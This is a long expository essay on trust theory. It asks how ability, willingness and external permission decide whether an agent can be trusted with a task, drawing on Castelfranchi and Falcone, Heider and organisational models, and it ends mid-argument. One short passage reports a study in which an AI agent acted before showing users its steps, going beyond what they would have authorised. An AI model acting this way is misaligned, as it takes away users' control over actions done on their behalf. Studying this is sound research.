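# Ability, willingness and external permission: judging whether an agent can be trusted with a task

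## The three conditions and what they are meant to explain

Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a task can ask whether the agent is able to do it, whether the agent is willing to do it, and whether the circumstances and rules allow it. Suppose a ward manager asks a nurse to give a patient an injection. The nurse may never have learned how to inject. A nurse who has learned may still not intend to do it, perhaps because the shift ends in ten minutes and someone else can do it. A trained and willing nurse may find that the drug is missing from the cabinet, or that no doctor has authorised its use. The patient goes without the injection in every case, but the manager has to respond differently to each, by arranging training, talking to the nurse, calling the pharmacy or finding the doctor.

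The three conditions are usually called ability, willingness and external factors. Ability covers the skills, knowledge and internal powers that the task needs. Willingness is the intention to do the task and to persist in it. External factors are conditions outside the agent that help or hinder the task, including both opportunity (the drug is in the cabinet) and permission (the doctor has signed). Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, two Italian cognitive scientists, built a well-known theory of trust on this division and meant it to apply to both people and software. The division is not perfectly sharp. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Transitivity in Trust*, count being available as part of willingness, though a nurse stuck on another ward seems willing but unavailable.

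In the example, the ward manager is the trustor, the agent that trusts, and the nurse is the trustee, the agent being trusted. The injection is the task, an action the trustor wants done because it serves one of the trustor's goals, in this case the patient's recovery. Manager and nurse are both cognitive agents, meaning that they can be described as acting on beliefs, goals and intentions. A computer program may also fit this description. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, hold that only a cognitive agent can trust, since an agent without goals has nothing at stake, but they allow the trustee to be something simpler. If the manager leaves the dose to an infusion pump, it makes no sense to ask whether the pump is willing. The more general question is whether the trustee will actually do what the trustor needs. When the trustee is a cognitive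 agent, this becomes a question of whether it is willing.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks from one agent to another, allows both the agent that assigns a task and the agent that receives it to be either a human or an AI. It includes the case of an AI giving work to a person, and points out that software in ride-hailing and logistics already allocates tasks to human workers.

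### Necessary conditions and sufficient ones

Stated exactly, the claim is that an agent performs a task only if it is able, willing and externally enabled to perform it. Write $D$ for "the agent does the task" and $A$, $W$ and $E$ for the three conditions, and the claim becomes

$$D \rightarrow (A \wedge W \wedge E).$$

Each condition is necessary, so if any of them is missing, the task does not get done. A stronger claim would reverse the arrow, $(A \wedge W \wedge E) \rightarrow D$, so that the conditions together suffice and an able, willing and enabled agent always performs the task. A manager who knows that the cabinet is empty needs only the weaker claim to conclude that no injection will happen. To conclude from the nurse's certificate, the nurse's promise and a full cabinet that an injection *will* happen, the manager needs the stronger claim, which is much harder to believe.

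A fire alarm may go off while the nurse is drawing up the dose. The nurse may pick up the wrong vial, as trained people sometimes do, or may follow the procedure correctly and be unlucky enough to have a patient who flinches. Castelfranchi and Falcone allow for some of this. On their account, the trustor must believe both that the trustee intends to act and that the intention is stable enough to last, and outside interference is among the things that lower the chance of success. They write that "Trust is never certainty", even when all of these conditions are in place.

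One could save the stronger claim by stretching the conditions, so that "externally enabled" includes the absence of fire alarms and "able" means able on this very occasion, without a slip. The conditions are then sufficient, but only because any failure counts as proof that one was missing, and no manager could check them before the injection. Herzig's *A minimal logic of trust*, which translates Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory into formal logic, makes the conditions sufficient by definition. In this logic, an agent may control a fact about the world and may attempt to change it, and whenever the agent does both, the fact changes at the next moment. In Herzig's example, one agent tries to turn on the heating and close a window but controls only the heating. A second agent controls the window but doesn't try to close it. The heating therefore comes on and the window stays open. Assuming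 that an agent with control never fails in an attempt keeps the logic small, as Herzig intended, but it gives no reason to expect that nurses who meet the three conditions will always succeed.

Luck can also produce counterexamples to the weaker claim, since a visitor with no training might once give a faultless injection. So "able" has to mean something like "able to do it dependably", and the claim has to be limited to tasks that agents carry out on purpose rather than by luck. This narrows the claim only slightly, because few trustors count on luck.

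Permission is a more awkward fit, because it is necessary for doing a task acceptably but necessary for doing it at all only where the agent or something else enforces the rule. An empty cabinet stops every nurse, whereas a missing signature stops only a nurse who respects the rule or faces a locked cabinet. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates carried out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent that can read files, run commands and send email. Students expressed dissatisfaction when the agent acted without showing them the step first, even where they rated the result a success. They complained that it had gone beyond what they would have authorised. The agent lacked their permission for those steps, but it was able to act and nothing stopped it.

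### Trustworthiness, trust and the decision to rely

Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, while trust is an attitude of the trustor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a survey of the philosophical literature, makes the same distinction. The nurse's training and intentions don't depend on what the manager thinks of them. The manager's trust consists of beliefs about them, and those beliefs can be wrong in either direction. In Herzig's example, experts judged many Covid-19 contact-tracing apps trustworthy by privacy standards, but many citizens still did not trust them. A swindler's victim makes the opposite mistake by trusting someone who is not trustworthy.

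Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, a doctoral dissertation on how machines might judge their human teammates, puts the relation between the two in a formula:

$$T(x, y, \tau, \epsilon) = B_x\big(TW_{y,\tau,\epsilon}(x)\big)$$

The trust $T$ of trustor $x$ in trustee $y$ is $x$'s belief $B_x$ about how trustworthy ($TW$) $y$ is for a task $\tau$ in an environment $\epsilon$. The environment includes the external factors.

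The last $x$ in the formula is there because trustworthiness, although it belongs to the trustee, can differ from one trustor to the next. *Relativistic Conceptions of Trustworthiness* (2021) gives the example of a military drone in an armed conflict, which is trustworthy for the side it belongs to but not for the other. Ability mostly carries over from one trustor to another, but willingness tends not to. Falcone and Castelfranchi observe that someone who does a job well for a friend may have no such reason to do it for a stranger, whereas someone who works for the money will presumably do the same for any new client.

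Deciding to rely on the trustee is a further step. Trust comes in degrees, which the formal versions of the theory represent as numbers, but the manager either hands over the syringe or does not. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, the decision depends partly on how much risk the trustor will accept. They allow for a harm so bad that the trustor refuses to risk it, however unlikely it is and however large the benefit. So a manager may think very highly of a nurse and still give a dangerous drug personally. When only one nurse is on the ward at night, the same manager may have to rely on someone they trust little. The encyclopedia describes a milder case, called therapeutic trust, in which parents leave the house or the car with teenagers who may well abuse the privilege, hoping the teenagers will grow into the responsibility. If trust is a belief in someone's trustworthiness, these parents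 rely on their children more than they trust them.

A person can also hold back from delegating for reasons unrelated to the trustee's qualities. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had already used AI how far they would hand various tasks over to AI agents. People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more. But in the same statistical analysis, people who thought automation would take away some of the fulfilment of doing the task themselves wanted it to do less. For example, someone can believe that an AI agent would write a decent wedding speech and still prefer to write it themselves.

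Philosophers also distinguish trust from *mere* reliance, a distinction that depends on something the three conditions leave out, namely why the trustee is willing. Someone who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed when it fails, but not betrayed. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Annette Baier holds that trusting someone means relying on that person's goodwill. Other writers require only that the trustee have some motive that lasts long enough. The three conditions fit this second view, since a nurse who gives the injection purely for fear of losing the job counts as willing. That seems good enough for predicting whether the patient gets the injection tonight, but over a year of unsupervised night shifts, the manager would want to know more about the nurse's motives.

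### Trust for a task

Trusting someone with one task doesn't mean trusting them with another. *Relativistic Conceptions of Trustworthiness* quotes a writer who would trust his wife to edit a paper but not to give medical advice or fly a plane. He adds that her motives towards him might be the same in each case. Her ability differs from task to task. *Contextual Trust* (2023) gives the example of someone who trusts a friend to drive, but not in heavy rain, so trust can vary even when the person and the action stay the same. On this view, an analysis of trust should explain what it means for A to trust B to do X in context C.

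For the same reason, no fixed list of virtues makes a person trustworthy in general. Centeio Jorge notes that punctuality may be the only trait that matters when success depends only on being somewhere on time.

Falcone and Castelfranchi reject the statement "X trusts Y" in favor of "X trusts Y about τ", where τ is the task. The change matters most when people rely on recommendations. Suppose a patient trusts her doctor and learns that the doctor trusts a mechanic. She has learned little about the mechanic unless she also thinks the doctor is a good judge of mechanics, because she trusted the doctor about medicine, and judging mechanics is a different task.

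People seem to adjust their trust in this way when the trustee is an AI agent. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' experiment used the same agent for every task, yet their trust in it fell to an average of 3.10 out of 5 when it drafted and sent an email to a professor, and their preference for it to ask before acting rose to 4.65. Checking which file to hand in for a grade carried higher stakes but did not have the same effect. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that the email stood out because it cannot be unsent and someone else will read it. The experiment had only twenty students and one question per rating, so it cannot show which feature of the task mattered, but the results are hard to reconcile with a single level of trust in the agent.

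Wheeler and colleagues' survey was much broader, covering 45 tasks from nine areas of life, with each person judging one task per area. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks, and more reluctant to delegate tasks involving mental health, physical health and professional work. The two studies appear to disagree about email, but one asked people to imagine a task, while the other had an agent actually send a message. "Communication" is also a broad label, and people who trust an agent to suggest wording may not trust it to send the message.

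Some philosophers object to tying trust to tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* records Karen Jones's objection that treating trust as a relation between a trustor, a trustee and a task misses a more basic kind of trust, which she calls basal trust and which terror often undermines. A commuter who walks through a crowded station without thinking of danger is not trusting any particular stranger to do any particular thing. Jones seems right about the commuter, but her objection matters less for the three questions, because a manager or program handing out work already has a specific task to assign.

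### Kinds of evidence

Philosophers and cognitive scientists argue about the concepts of ability, willingness and external permission, largely from cases like the drone and the mechanic. Logicians and computer scientists build formal models of the three conditions, and some simulate artificial agents choosing partners. Experimenters study how people judge machines, as in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), and how a machine might judge people, as in Centeio Jorge's user studies. Researchers have recently begun to test whether language models tell the conditions apart when they reason about trust.

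## Where the division comes from: theories of how people judge one another

Psychologists and management researchers had divided action into similar parts well before Castelfranchi and Falcone applied the division to trust between people and software. The Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider gave an early and influential version in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). The book is a study of the concepts that ordinary people use to explain one another's behaviour, such as "can", "want", "intend" and "ought". According to the biographical essay *Fritz Heider* (Malle and Ickes, 2000), he worked on it for 15 years and read fables, plays and novels for clues to how people make sense of each other.

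Heider began by studying how people perceive objects. Only light reaches the eye, yet a person looking at a house sees a house. He called this reconstruction of a thing from its effects "attribution", and later extended the word to how people perceive one another. A manager who sees a nurse hesitate over a syringe must similarly infer an unseen cause, perhaps reluctance or a gap in training.

### "Can" and "try"

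In Heider's analysis, reaching a goal depends on whether the person *can* reach it and whether the person *tries*. "Can" is broader than ability because it depends on how the person's power, which includes skill, strength and intelligence, compares with the difficulty that the environment presents. A nurse who easily puts a drip into a healthy adult may fail with a dehydrated infant, whose veins are harder to find, even though the nurse's power is the same in both cases. "Trying" consists of intention, which is what the person is trying to do, and exertion, which is how hard the person works at it.

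Heider held that a person needs both "can" and "try" to reach a goal, as Weiner and Kukla (1970) explain in *An Attributional Analysis of Achievement Motivation*. With $D$ again standing for "the agent does the task", his claim becomes

$$D \rightarrow (\text{can} \wedge \text{try}), \qquad \text{can} = f(\text{power}, \text{difficulty}).$$

This has the same ingredients as the claim about ability, willingness and external factors, but Heider groups ability and external factors together. The grouping shows that ability and circumstances can make up for each other, which a list of three separate conditions tends to hide. A manager with an inexperienced nurse can train the nurse or assign an easier patient, and either may be enough, but no amount of skill or ease can make up for a lack of effort.

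Permission is harder to place. Heider analysed "ought" in its own chapter, and requests and commands in another. A doctor's missing signature doesn't clearly fit under either power or difficulty. The rule requiring it adds to the difficulty if it is enforced, but otherwise it can only affect whether the nurse tries.

Malle and Ickes, and Malle again in *Fritz Heider's Legacy*, argue that later psychologists misread Heider by reducing his analysis to a contrast between causes in the person and causes in the situation. In their reading, Heider's central distinction was between intentional and unintentional behaviour. The misreading matters for trust because ability and willingness both belong to the person. Someone who sorts causes only into "person" and "situation" will put the nurse who can't give the injection in the same category as the nurse who won't.

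Heider also distinguished why somebody succeeded or failed, which depends on ability, effort, difficulty or luck, from why they acted at all, which depends on their reasons. An intention is what a person is trying to do, and a reason is why they are trying to do it. Two nurses may both intend to give an injection, one out of concern for the patient and the other because the ward sister is watching.

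People also apply this vocabulary to things that aren't people. In 1944 Heider and his student Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of moving geometric shapes, and almost all of the viewers described the shapes as agents that loved, hated and fought. Psychologists usually take this as evidence that people project intentions onto whatever moves, but the viewers may simply have understood Heider's story. Malle and Ickes point out that he had planned the film as a story about a bully who intrudes on a pair of lovers or friends. This makes the film weaker evidence that people see willingness where there is none.

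### Do people really judge by "can" and "try"?

Weiner and Kukla tested how ability and effort affect praise and blame. In their first experiment, 20 male students at the University of California, Los Angeles, imagined they were schoolteachers giving feedback on an exam. They learned whether each pupil had ability, whether the pupil had made an effort, and which of five results the pupil had got, from excellent to clear failure. They could then give the pupil up to five gold stars as a reward or up to five red stars as a punishment.

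Among pupils with the same result, those who had made an effort received more reward and less punishment than those who had not. More able pupils, however, got less credit than less able ones for the same result. A group of 47 student teachers later showed the same pattern, with effort counting for more than ability.

Weiner and Kukla suggest that this may be reasonable, since effort can respond to reward and punishment while ability stays fairly constant. They also cite an earlier study in which people rarely said that a debtor who was willing but unable to repay had broken a moral obligation, but often said so of one who was able but unwilling. In both studies, people judged the person differently even though the outcome was the same, which is good evidence that they treat inability and unwillingness as different kinds of failure.

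The evidence about trust is less direct. The experimenters told the students who had ability and who had tried, so the students did not have to work this out themselves. They were also judging finished exams rather than choosing someone to rely on. A teacher who gives a struggling pupil extra gold stars for effort might still ask a more able pupil to do the accounts for the school fair.

*Programming Common Sense* raises the more basic objection that some of these results may not need experiments. It treats Heider's analysis as an account of what ordinary explanations mean, and presents a computer model of that analysis from which several published findings follow by logic alone. The objection seems right for the claim that a person must try in order to succeed on purpose. It seems less right for the experiment with the stars, because nothing in the meaning of "can" requires a teacher to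 be harder on able pupils. Weiner and Kukla also found no detectable effect of ability when they repeated that experiment with 18 high-school students from a poorer community, and a result that follows from the meaning of words should not depend on who takes part.

### Opportunity as a factor of its own

Heider counted opportunity and luck among the environmental conditions of success, but management researchers long paid them less attention. They usually explained a worker's performance by ability and motivation, which managers still call "skill and will". In *The Missing Opportunity in Organizational Research*, Blumberg and Pringle (1982) argued that theories of work performance predicted individual performance so weakly and inconsistently because they neglected the opportunity to perform and how it interacts with the factors that researchers did measure.

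The word "interacts" matters because the effect of ability can depend on outside conditions. Suppose skilled nurses can give 20 injections in a shift and less skilled nurses 10. On a well-stocked ward, the gap between them is 10 injections. On a ward where the pharmacy delivers only five doses per nurse, everyone gives five and there is no gap. A researcher who studies equal numbers of nurses from both wards without recording the supplies will find an average gap of five injections, and will conclude that skill matters half as much as it does on a well-stocked ward. The researcher has measured skill correctly but wrongly expects it to have the same effect everywhere.

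Blumberg and Pringle therefore proposed a model in which three factors interact. PeopleShift's *Blumberg Model of Performance*, a summary for managers, names the other two as capacity and willingness. The simplest way to write an interaction of this kind is as a product:

$$\text{performance} = \text{capacity} \times \text{willingness} \times \text{opportunity}.$$

If each factor runs from 0 to 1, multiplying them gives a worker with 0.9 for capacity, 0.9 for willingness and 0.1 for opportunity a score of about 0.08. Averaging them would give 0.63, which is far too high for a nurse with almost no drugs to give. The product is zero when any factor is zero, which matches the claim that each condition is necessary.

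This is the closest of the human models to the three-part division, though it was built to explain performance rather than trust. PeopleShift observes that leaders often hold workers solely responsible for their performance, even though leaders help to shape the opportunity to perform. A ward manager who forgets to order the drug has caused the missed injection as surely as a nurse who forgets to give it. The 1982 article was a theoretical proposal, however. It offers an explanation for why earlier predictions failed, but does not show how much measuring opportunity improves them.

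### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Trust research took a different route. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, reviewed more than 20 earlier accounts of what makes people trust someone. Several of these already paired ability with intention. The psychologist Morton Deutsch, for instance, wrote in 1960 that a trusting person must be confident that the other has both the ability and the intention to produce the hoped-for result. Other authors had much longer lists, in one case of 10 characteristics. Mayer and colleagues reduced them to three, whose initials give the ABI model its name:

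- **Ability** is the set of skills, competencies and characteristics that give a person influence within some particular domain. A good technical analyst may be a poor choice for a first call to an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wants to do good to the trustor, apart from any selfish profit motive. The standard example is a mentor who helps a protégé without being required to and without any outside reward.
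- **Integrity** is the trustor's perception that the trustee keeps to a set of principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Somebody who consistently pursues profit at all costs has a principle, but lacks integrity in the eyes of a trustor who rejects it.

A footnote in the paper traces a similar trio back to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, where a speaker's credibility depends on intelligence, character and goodwill.

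The three factors can vary separately. A mentor may be honest and know the company well but have no particular attachment to the protégé, who would then hesitate to admit a mistake. A kind mentor with no political sense might tell the wrong person about the mistake and damage the protégé's career. Mayer and colleagues conclude that a perceived lack of any one factor can undermine trust, but they don't treat all three as strictly necessary. They leave open whether an employee would trust a manager who is unfair to everyone else but has repeatedly protected that employee.

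They also expect the weight of the factors to change over time. A new employee can learn about a manager's integrity from colleagues, but has to deal with the manager to learn about their benevolence. Integrity should therefore matter most at the start of a relationship, and benevolence should matter more as the relationship develops.

In Mayer and colleagues' model, trust depends on how the trustor perceives the trustee and on the trustor's *propensity to trust*, a stable tendency to trust others in general that varies from person to person. This propensity matters most before the trustor knows anything about the trustee, but it can also affect how much the trustor makes of what they later learn. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party. The trustor expects the other party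 to do something that matters to the trustor. The willingness in this definition is the trustor's willingness to take a risk, not the trustee's willingness to do the task.

The trustor then compares trust with the perceived risk of the situation. If $A$, $B$ and $I$ are perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, $P$ is propensity to trust and $R$ is perceived risk, the model says

$$T = f(A, B, I, P), \qquad \text{and the trustor relies on the trustee if } T > R.$$

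Mayer and colleagues do not specify $f$. The comparison makes sense if $T$ measures how much risk the trustor would accept from this trustee. Once the trustor has taken the risk, a good result improves their view of the trustee's ability, benevolence or integrity and a bad result damages it, which affects their next judgement.

Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, tested part of this in a 14-month study of a company, which included a nine-month quasi-experiment (a comparison without full random assignment). Introducing an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable increased their trust in top management. The three factors mediated the effect, meaning that employees' view of the system was linked to trust through their view of the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity. This supports the idea that the three factors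 help to produce trust, but it does not show whether a fourth factor, for conditions outside the managers' control, would have explained more.

In a 2007 review of research on first impressions, the psychologists Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Peter Glick concluded that people judge one another mainly on a simpler pair of qualities, warmth and competence. Warmth is about what the other person seems to intend, and competence is about whether they seem able to carry it out. This is close to Deutsch's pairing of intention and ability, though a warm person may not intend to do a particular task.

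### How the models line up

| Model | Ability | Willingness | External factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heider | Power | Trying: intention and exertion | Difficulty, which combines with power to give "can"; also opportunity and luck |
| Blumberg and Pringle | Capacity | Willingness | Opportunity |
| Mayer and colleagues | Ability | Benevolence and integrity, as reasons to be willing | None of the three factors; partly context and perceived risk |
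| Fiske, Cuddy and Glick | Competence | Warmth, as a sign of good intentions | None |

In the willingness column, Heider's intention is a state of the person at the time of acting, while benevolence and integrity are reasons why a person might have that intention. People can also have other reasons. A plumber who turns up because the customer is paying is willing to do the job, but Mayer and colleagues expressly exclude the profit motive from benevolence. In their terms, the customer may be able to cooperate with the plumber without much trust, since doing the job already serves the plumber's own interests. Benevolence and integrity also do not guarantee the intention to do a particular task. A kind and honest nurse may have decided that another patient needs attention first.

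A person's reasons matter more than their present intention when the trustor has to predict what the person will do in situations neither has foreseen. For example, a protégé who confides in a mentor cannot list in advance every way the mentor might misuse the information.

### What the ABI model does with external conditions

None of the three ABI factors describes the trustee's surroundings. This omission is defensible because Mayer and colleagues wanted to explain why the same trustor trusts some people more than others. Two nurses on the same ward use the same drug cabinet, so its contents can't explain why their manager trusts one more than the other. The omission becomes a problem when trustees' circumstances differ, or when the manager has to decide whether to hand over the task at all.

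When Mayer and colleagues discuss context, they in effect treat some external conditions as part of ability. In their example, a protégé believes that a mentor can advance the protégé's career, until top management changes its philosophy. The mentor's skills haven't changed, but the protégé now rates the mentor's ability lower. Ability in this sense is the same as Heider's "can", but without his separate terms for power and difficulty. The lower rating may be a good prediction, but it leaves out the reason, so the protégé can't tell from it whether to look for a more skilled mentor or wait for the politics to change.

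Context works differently in their example about integrity. A middle manager makes a decision that seems inconsistent with earlier ones, and employees begin to doubt the manager's integrity. The doubt disappears when they learn that the order came from above. The employees excuse the manager because of the circumstances, whereas the protégé rated the mentor lower for circumstances that were equally beyond the mentor's control. The two cases are consistent only if "ability" means what someone can achieve in the present situation while "integrity" describes the person's character.

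External conditions could also count as part of perceived risk, which Mayer and colleagues define as the trustor's beliefs about likely gains and losses, apart from any that concern the particular trustee. An empty drug cabinet seems to fit this definition, since it makes a bad outcome more likely whichever nurse is on duty. But perceived risk also includes the stakes. A dangerous drug that is in stock and a harmless vitamin that is out of stock might produce the same value of $R$, though the manager should closely supervise the injection of the drug and call the pharmacy about the vitamin.

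A further difficulty with the rule $T > R$ is that it implies that, for any given level of risk, a sufficiently trusted nurse is worth relying on. That is sensible when the risk is that something may go wrong, but a nurse cannot give a drug that is missing from the cabinet, however much the manager trusts them. Setting $R$ higher than any possible level of trust whenever the task is impossible would mean that the manager had already checked the cabinet separately, which is what a third condition requires.

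The omission could do the most harm after a failure. Mayer and colleagues say that when an employee performs well or badly, the manager may attribute the result to ability, benevolence or integrity, depending on the situation. They don't list the surroundings as a fourth possible cause here, although their discussion of context allows for it. For example, they note that under a strong control system people may attribute a trustee's good behaviour to the controls. A manager who considered only the three factors would think less of a nurse because the pharmacy failed to deliver, and might then give the next injection to someone less able.

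A missing authorisation can mislead the manager in a similar way. Suppose the doctor hasn't signed for the drug and the nurse refuses to give it. The injection doesn't happen, partly because the nurse has integrity, and a less principled nurse might have gone ahead. A manager who doesn't know the signature is missing may mistake the refusal for unwillingness, when it is a reason to trust the nurse more.

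## Castelfranchi and Falcone's case for dividing trust into beliefs

Heider, Blumberg and Pringle, and Mayer and colleagues all wrote about how people judge other people. Castelfranchi and Falcone wrote *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification* (1998) for researchers who build multi-agent systems (MAS), in which many programs pass tasks to one another. Before such a program delegates a task, it needs an explicit account of what to believe about the other program. Castelfranchi and Falcone developed their account in several more papers and at book length in *Trust Theory* (2010).

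Castelfranchi and Falcone's account of trust starts from the trustor's goal. Their book draws on Sandro Castaldo's survey of 72 definitions of trust from the 1960s to the 1990s, in which words such as "expect" occurred 24 times and words for competence only seven. Castelfranchi and Falcone object that such definitions often leave out the goal, even though a trustor always relies on the trustee to achieve something. The goal determines which of the trustee's abilities matter. For example, the nurse's skill with a syringe matters because the ward manager wants the patient to recover.

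Trust itself, on this account, consists of beliefs. Castelfranchi and Falcone listed seven in their 2000 paper:

| Belief | What the ward manager believes | Place in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The nurse can give the injection | Basic |
| Disposition | The nurse will actually give it | Basic |
| Willingness | The nurse has decided to give it | Part of disposition, if the trustee is a cognitive agent |
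| Persistence | The nurse will not have a change of mind | Part of disposition, if the trustee is a cognitive agent |
| Self-confidence | The nurse knows that they can give it | Supporting |
| Dependence | The manager needs the nurse, or does better with the nurse than without | Supporting; concerns the decision to rely |
| Fulfilment | The patient will get the drug, thanks to the nurse | The overall expectation |

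The two basic beliefs are that the agent is competent and that it is disposed to do the task. Even an infusion pump can have such a disposition. A nurse's disposition consists of willingness and persistence, because nurses give injections by intending to and then sticking to the intention. Self-confidence probably matters for the same reason. A nurse who doubts that they can find the vein may never form the intention, or may drop it at the bedside. A manager shouldn't rely too much on confidence, though, because an incompetent nurse may be very confident.

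Dependence is about the manager's own position. It is strong if the manager has no other way to get the injection done, and weak if leaving it to the nurse is merely the better option. Fulfilment is the belief that the goal will come about, and a person can hold it without trusting anyone in particular. For example, a patient may trust that an infection will clear up without knowing what will clear it.

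### Trust in the nurse and trust in the outcome

Castelfranchi and Falcone account for the drug cabinet, which has no separate entry in the list, by distinguishing internal trust from a wider trust that the whole undertaking will succeed. Internal trust is trust in the trustee's competence and disposition. The wider trust adds beliefs about external conditions, which Durante, in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, sorts into positive conditions, such as opportunities and resources, and negative ones, such as the absence of interference.

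Ability and willingness are therefore beliefs about the trustee, while external permission is a belief about the circumstances. A manager who begins to doubt the pharmacy still trusts the nurse as much as before, and is only less sure that the patient will get the drug. Not every version of the theory groups the beliefs this way, however. *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, by Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, lists opportunity alongside skill and willingness as a property of the trustee.

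The two kinds of trust also affect each other. A resourceful nurse who finds the cabinet empty will borrow the drug from the next ward, and Castelfranchi and Falcone count this ability to find opportunities as part of internal trust. Conversely, a manager who hears that the ward is in chaos may begin to doubt a nurse who has only worked on quiet wards. Each kind of trust can also make up for a lack of the other. The manager might put a new nurse on the well-supplied ward and send a trusted one to the ward where supplies keep going missing.

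Another belief, that there is no danger, doesn't involve a task. A visitor who dozes off in a hospital waiting room wants only that the strangers there do no harm. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this passive trust. It is close to what Karen Jones calls basal trust, so the theory has some room for her unthinking commuter. *Social Trust* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2001) links passive trust to benevolence, since believing that other people are well disposed towards us supports the feeling that they won't hurt us. *A Belief-Based Model of Trust* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2004) includes "unharmfulness" as a component alongside competence and disposition.

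Few managers go through all these beliefs before delegating a task. Castelfranchi and Falcone present the explicit list as an ideal case. They also allow for trust that is just routine or a feeling, where the same beliefs are only tacit or potential. This makes the theory more believable but harder to refute, because a person who denies having one of the beliefs may still hold it tacitly.

### Is trust just a probability?

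A manager could simply estimate how likely the nurse is to give the injection, without dividing trust into beliefs. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust in roughly this way in 1988. For him, trusting someone means thinking it probable enough that they will do something helpful, or at least harmless, to consider cooperating with them.

James Coleman, another sociologist, treated trust as a bet. Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, retells his example of a Norwegian shipowner who needed £200,000 to pay an Amsterdam shipyard for repairs. The shipowner telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, and a manager there lent him the money without a contract. If $p$ is the chance that the borrower repays, $G$ is what the bank gains if he does and $L$ is what it loses if he doesn't, Coleman's rule is to place the bet when

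$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{L}{G}.$$

Suppose the bank could lose the whole £200,000 or gain £10,000 in interest and later business. The right-hand side is then 20, so the banker should lend only if $p$ is above about 0.95.

If the banker made the loan because he worked out that it was worth the risk, adding that he trusted the shipowner explains nothing more. The economist Oliver Williamson drew this awkward conclusion from definitions like these, and in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993) he called such talk of trust "redundant at best". In Cohen's reading, it is also misleading, because the word suggests something other than calculation. Williamson would keep the word only for a few special relations between family, friends and lovers.

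Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that trust is more than a subjective probability. Unlike risk, which concerns an outcome, trust concerns a person and consists largely of beliefs about that person's abilities, motives and state of mind. The trustor derives a probability from these beliefs. Castelfranchi and Falcone do agree with Williamson that if trust were only a subjective probability, economists should drop the word.

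Castelfranchi and Falcone illustrate this with an anxious father, Mr Brown, who is afraid that a young man accompanying his daughter might assault her. Mr Brown's son goes to the same school as the young man. They doubt that Mr Brown will ask his son for the probability of an assault. They think he will ask what the young man is like, and about his upbringing, character and morals, but not whether he can draw or what colour his car is. They argue that a theory that starts from the probability can't explain why some of this information should change the estimate and the rest should not.

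The example is about passive trust, since Mr Brown is not relying on the young man's skill at anything, but the same argument applies to tasks. The manager asks whether the nurse has injected infants before and what time the shift ends, and each question is about one of the beliefs in the list.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also object to the situations game theorists choose to study. The economist Michael Bacharach and Gambetta define trust as arising only when trusting someone gives that person a selfish reason to let the trustor down, as a loan gives the borrower a reason to keep the money. Two nurses lifting a heavy patient have no such reason, because both want the patient safely in bed, yet each depends on the other not to let go. Trusting someone can even give them a reason to do well, as when it gives a new nurse the chance to show their ability. Deutsch had earlier limited trust to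 cases where the trustor stands to lose more than they could gain. Castelfranchi and Falcone reject this limit too, though they agree that greater risks call for more trust.

### What to do about a low estimate

The most important practical argument for dividing trust into beliefs is that it helps a manager find a remedy when trust is low. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that a manager who has only a low number can do nothing but hope. Knowing which belief is responsible for the low number usually gives the manager something better to try.

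Suppose four nurses each have about an even chance of getting an injection done. The first is half-trained. The second is skilled but reluctant. The third needs a doctor's signature to open a locked cabinet, and the doctor may not sign in time. For the fourth, skill, willingness and permission are each slightly in doubt. The table gives the probability of each condition for each nurse, and the overall chance, which is the product of the three. It assumes each remedy works perfectly and nothing else can go wrong.

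| Nurse | Able | Willing | Enabled | Chance now | After training | After persuasion | After authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reluctant | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Unauthorised | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Doubtful throughout | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For each of the first three nurses, one remedy solves the problem and the other two achieve little or nothing. The fourth nurse needs some of all three, and no single remedy raises the chance of success above 0.64. A manager who knows only that the chance is about a half can't tell these cases apart. The wrong remedy can also do harm, because putting pressure on the unauthorised nurse amounts to asking them to force the lock.

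Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish internal trust, which concerns the trustee, from external trust, which concerns the circumstances, and the two call for different remedies. If the problem lies in the circumstances, the trustor should provide safeguards, rules or infrastructure. If it lies in the trustee, the trustor should work on the trustee's motives, skills or self-confidence. They concede that economists can treat some of these remedies as incentives, since a promise or a rule may change what the trustee stands to gain. Training, however, changes what a trustee such as a nurse can do, and may leave the rewards unchanged.

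### What a defender of probability can reply

The table, however, contains nothing but probabilities. Someone who sides with Gambetta can accept every number in it, and can write the manager's estimate as

$$P(D) = P(A)\,P(W \mid A)\,P(E \mid A, W)\,P(D \mid A, W, E),$$

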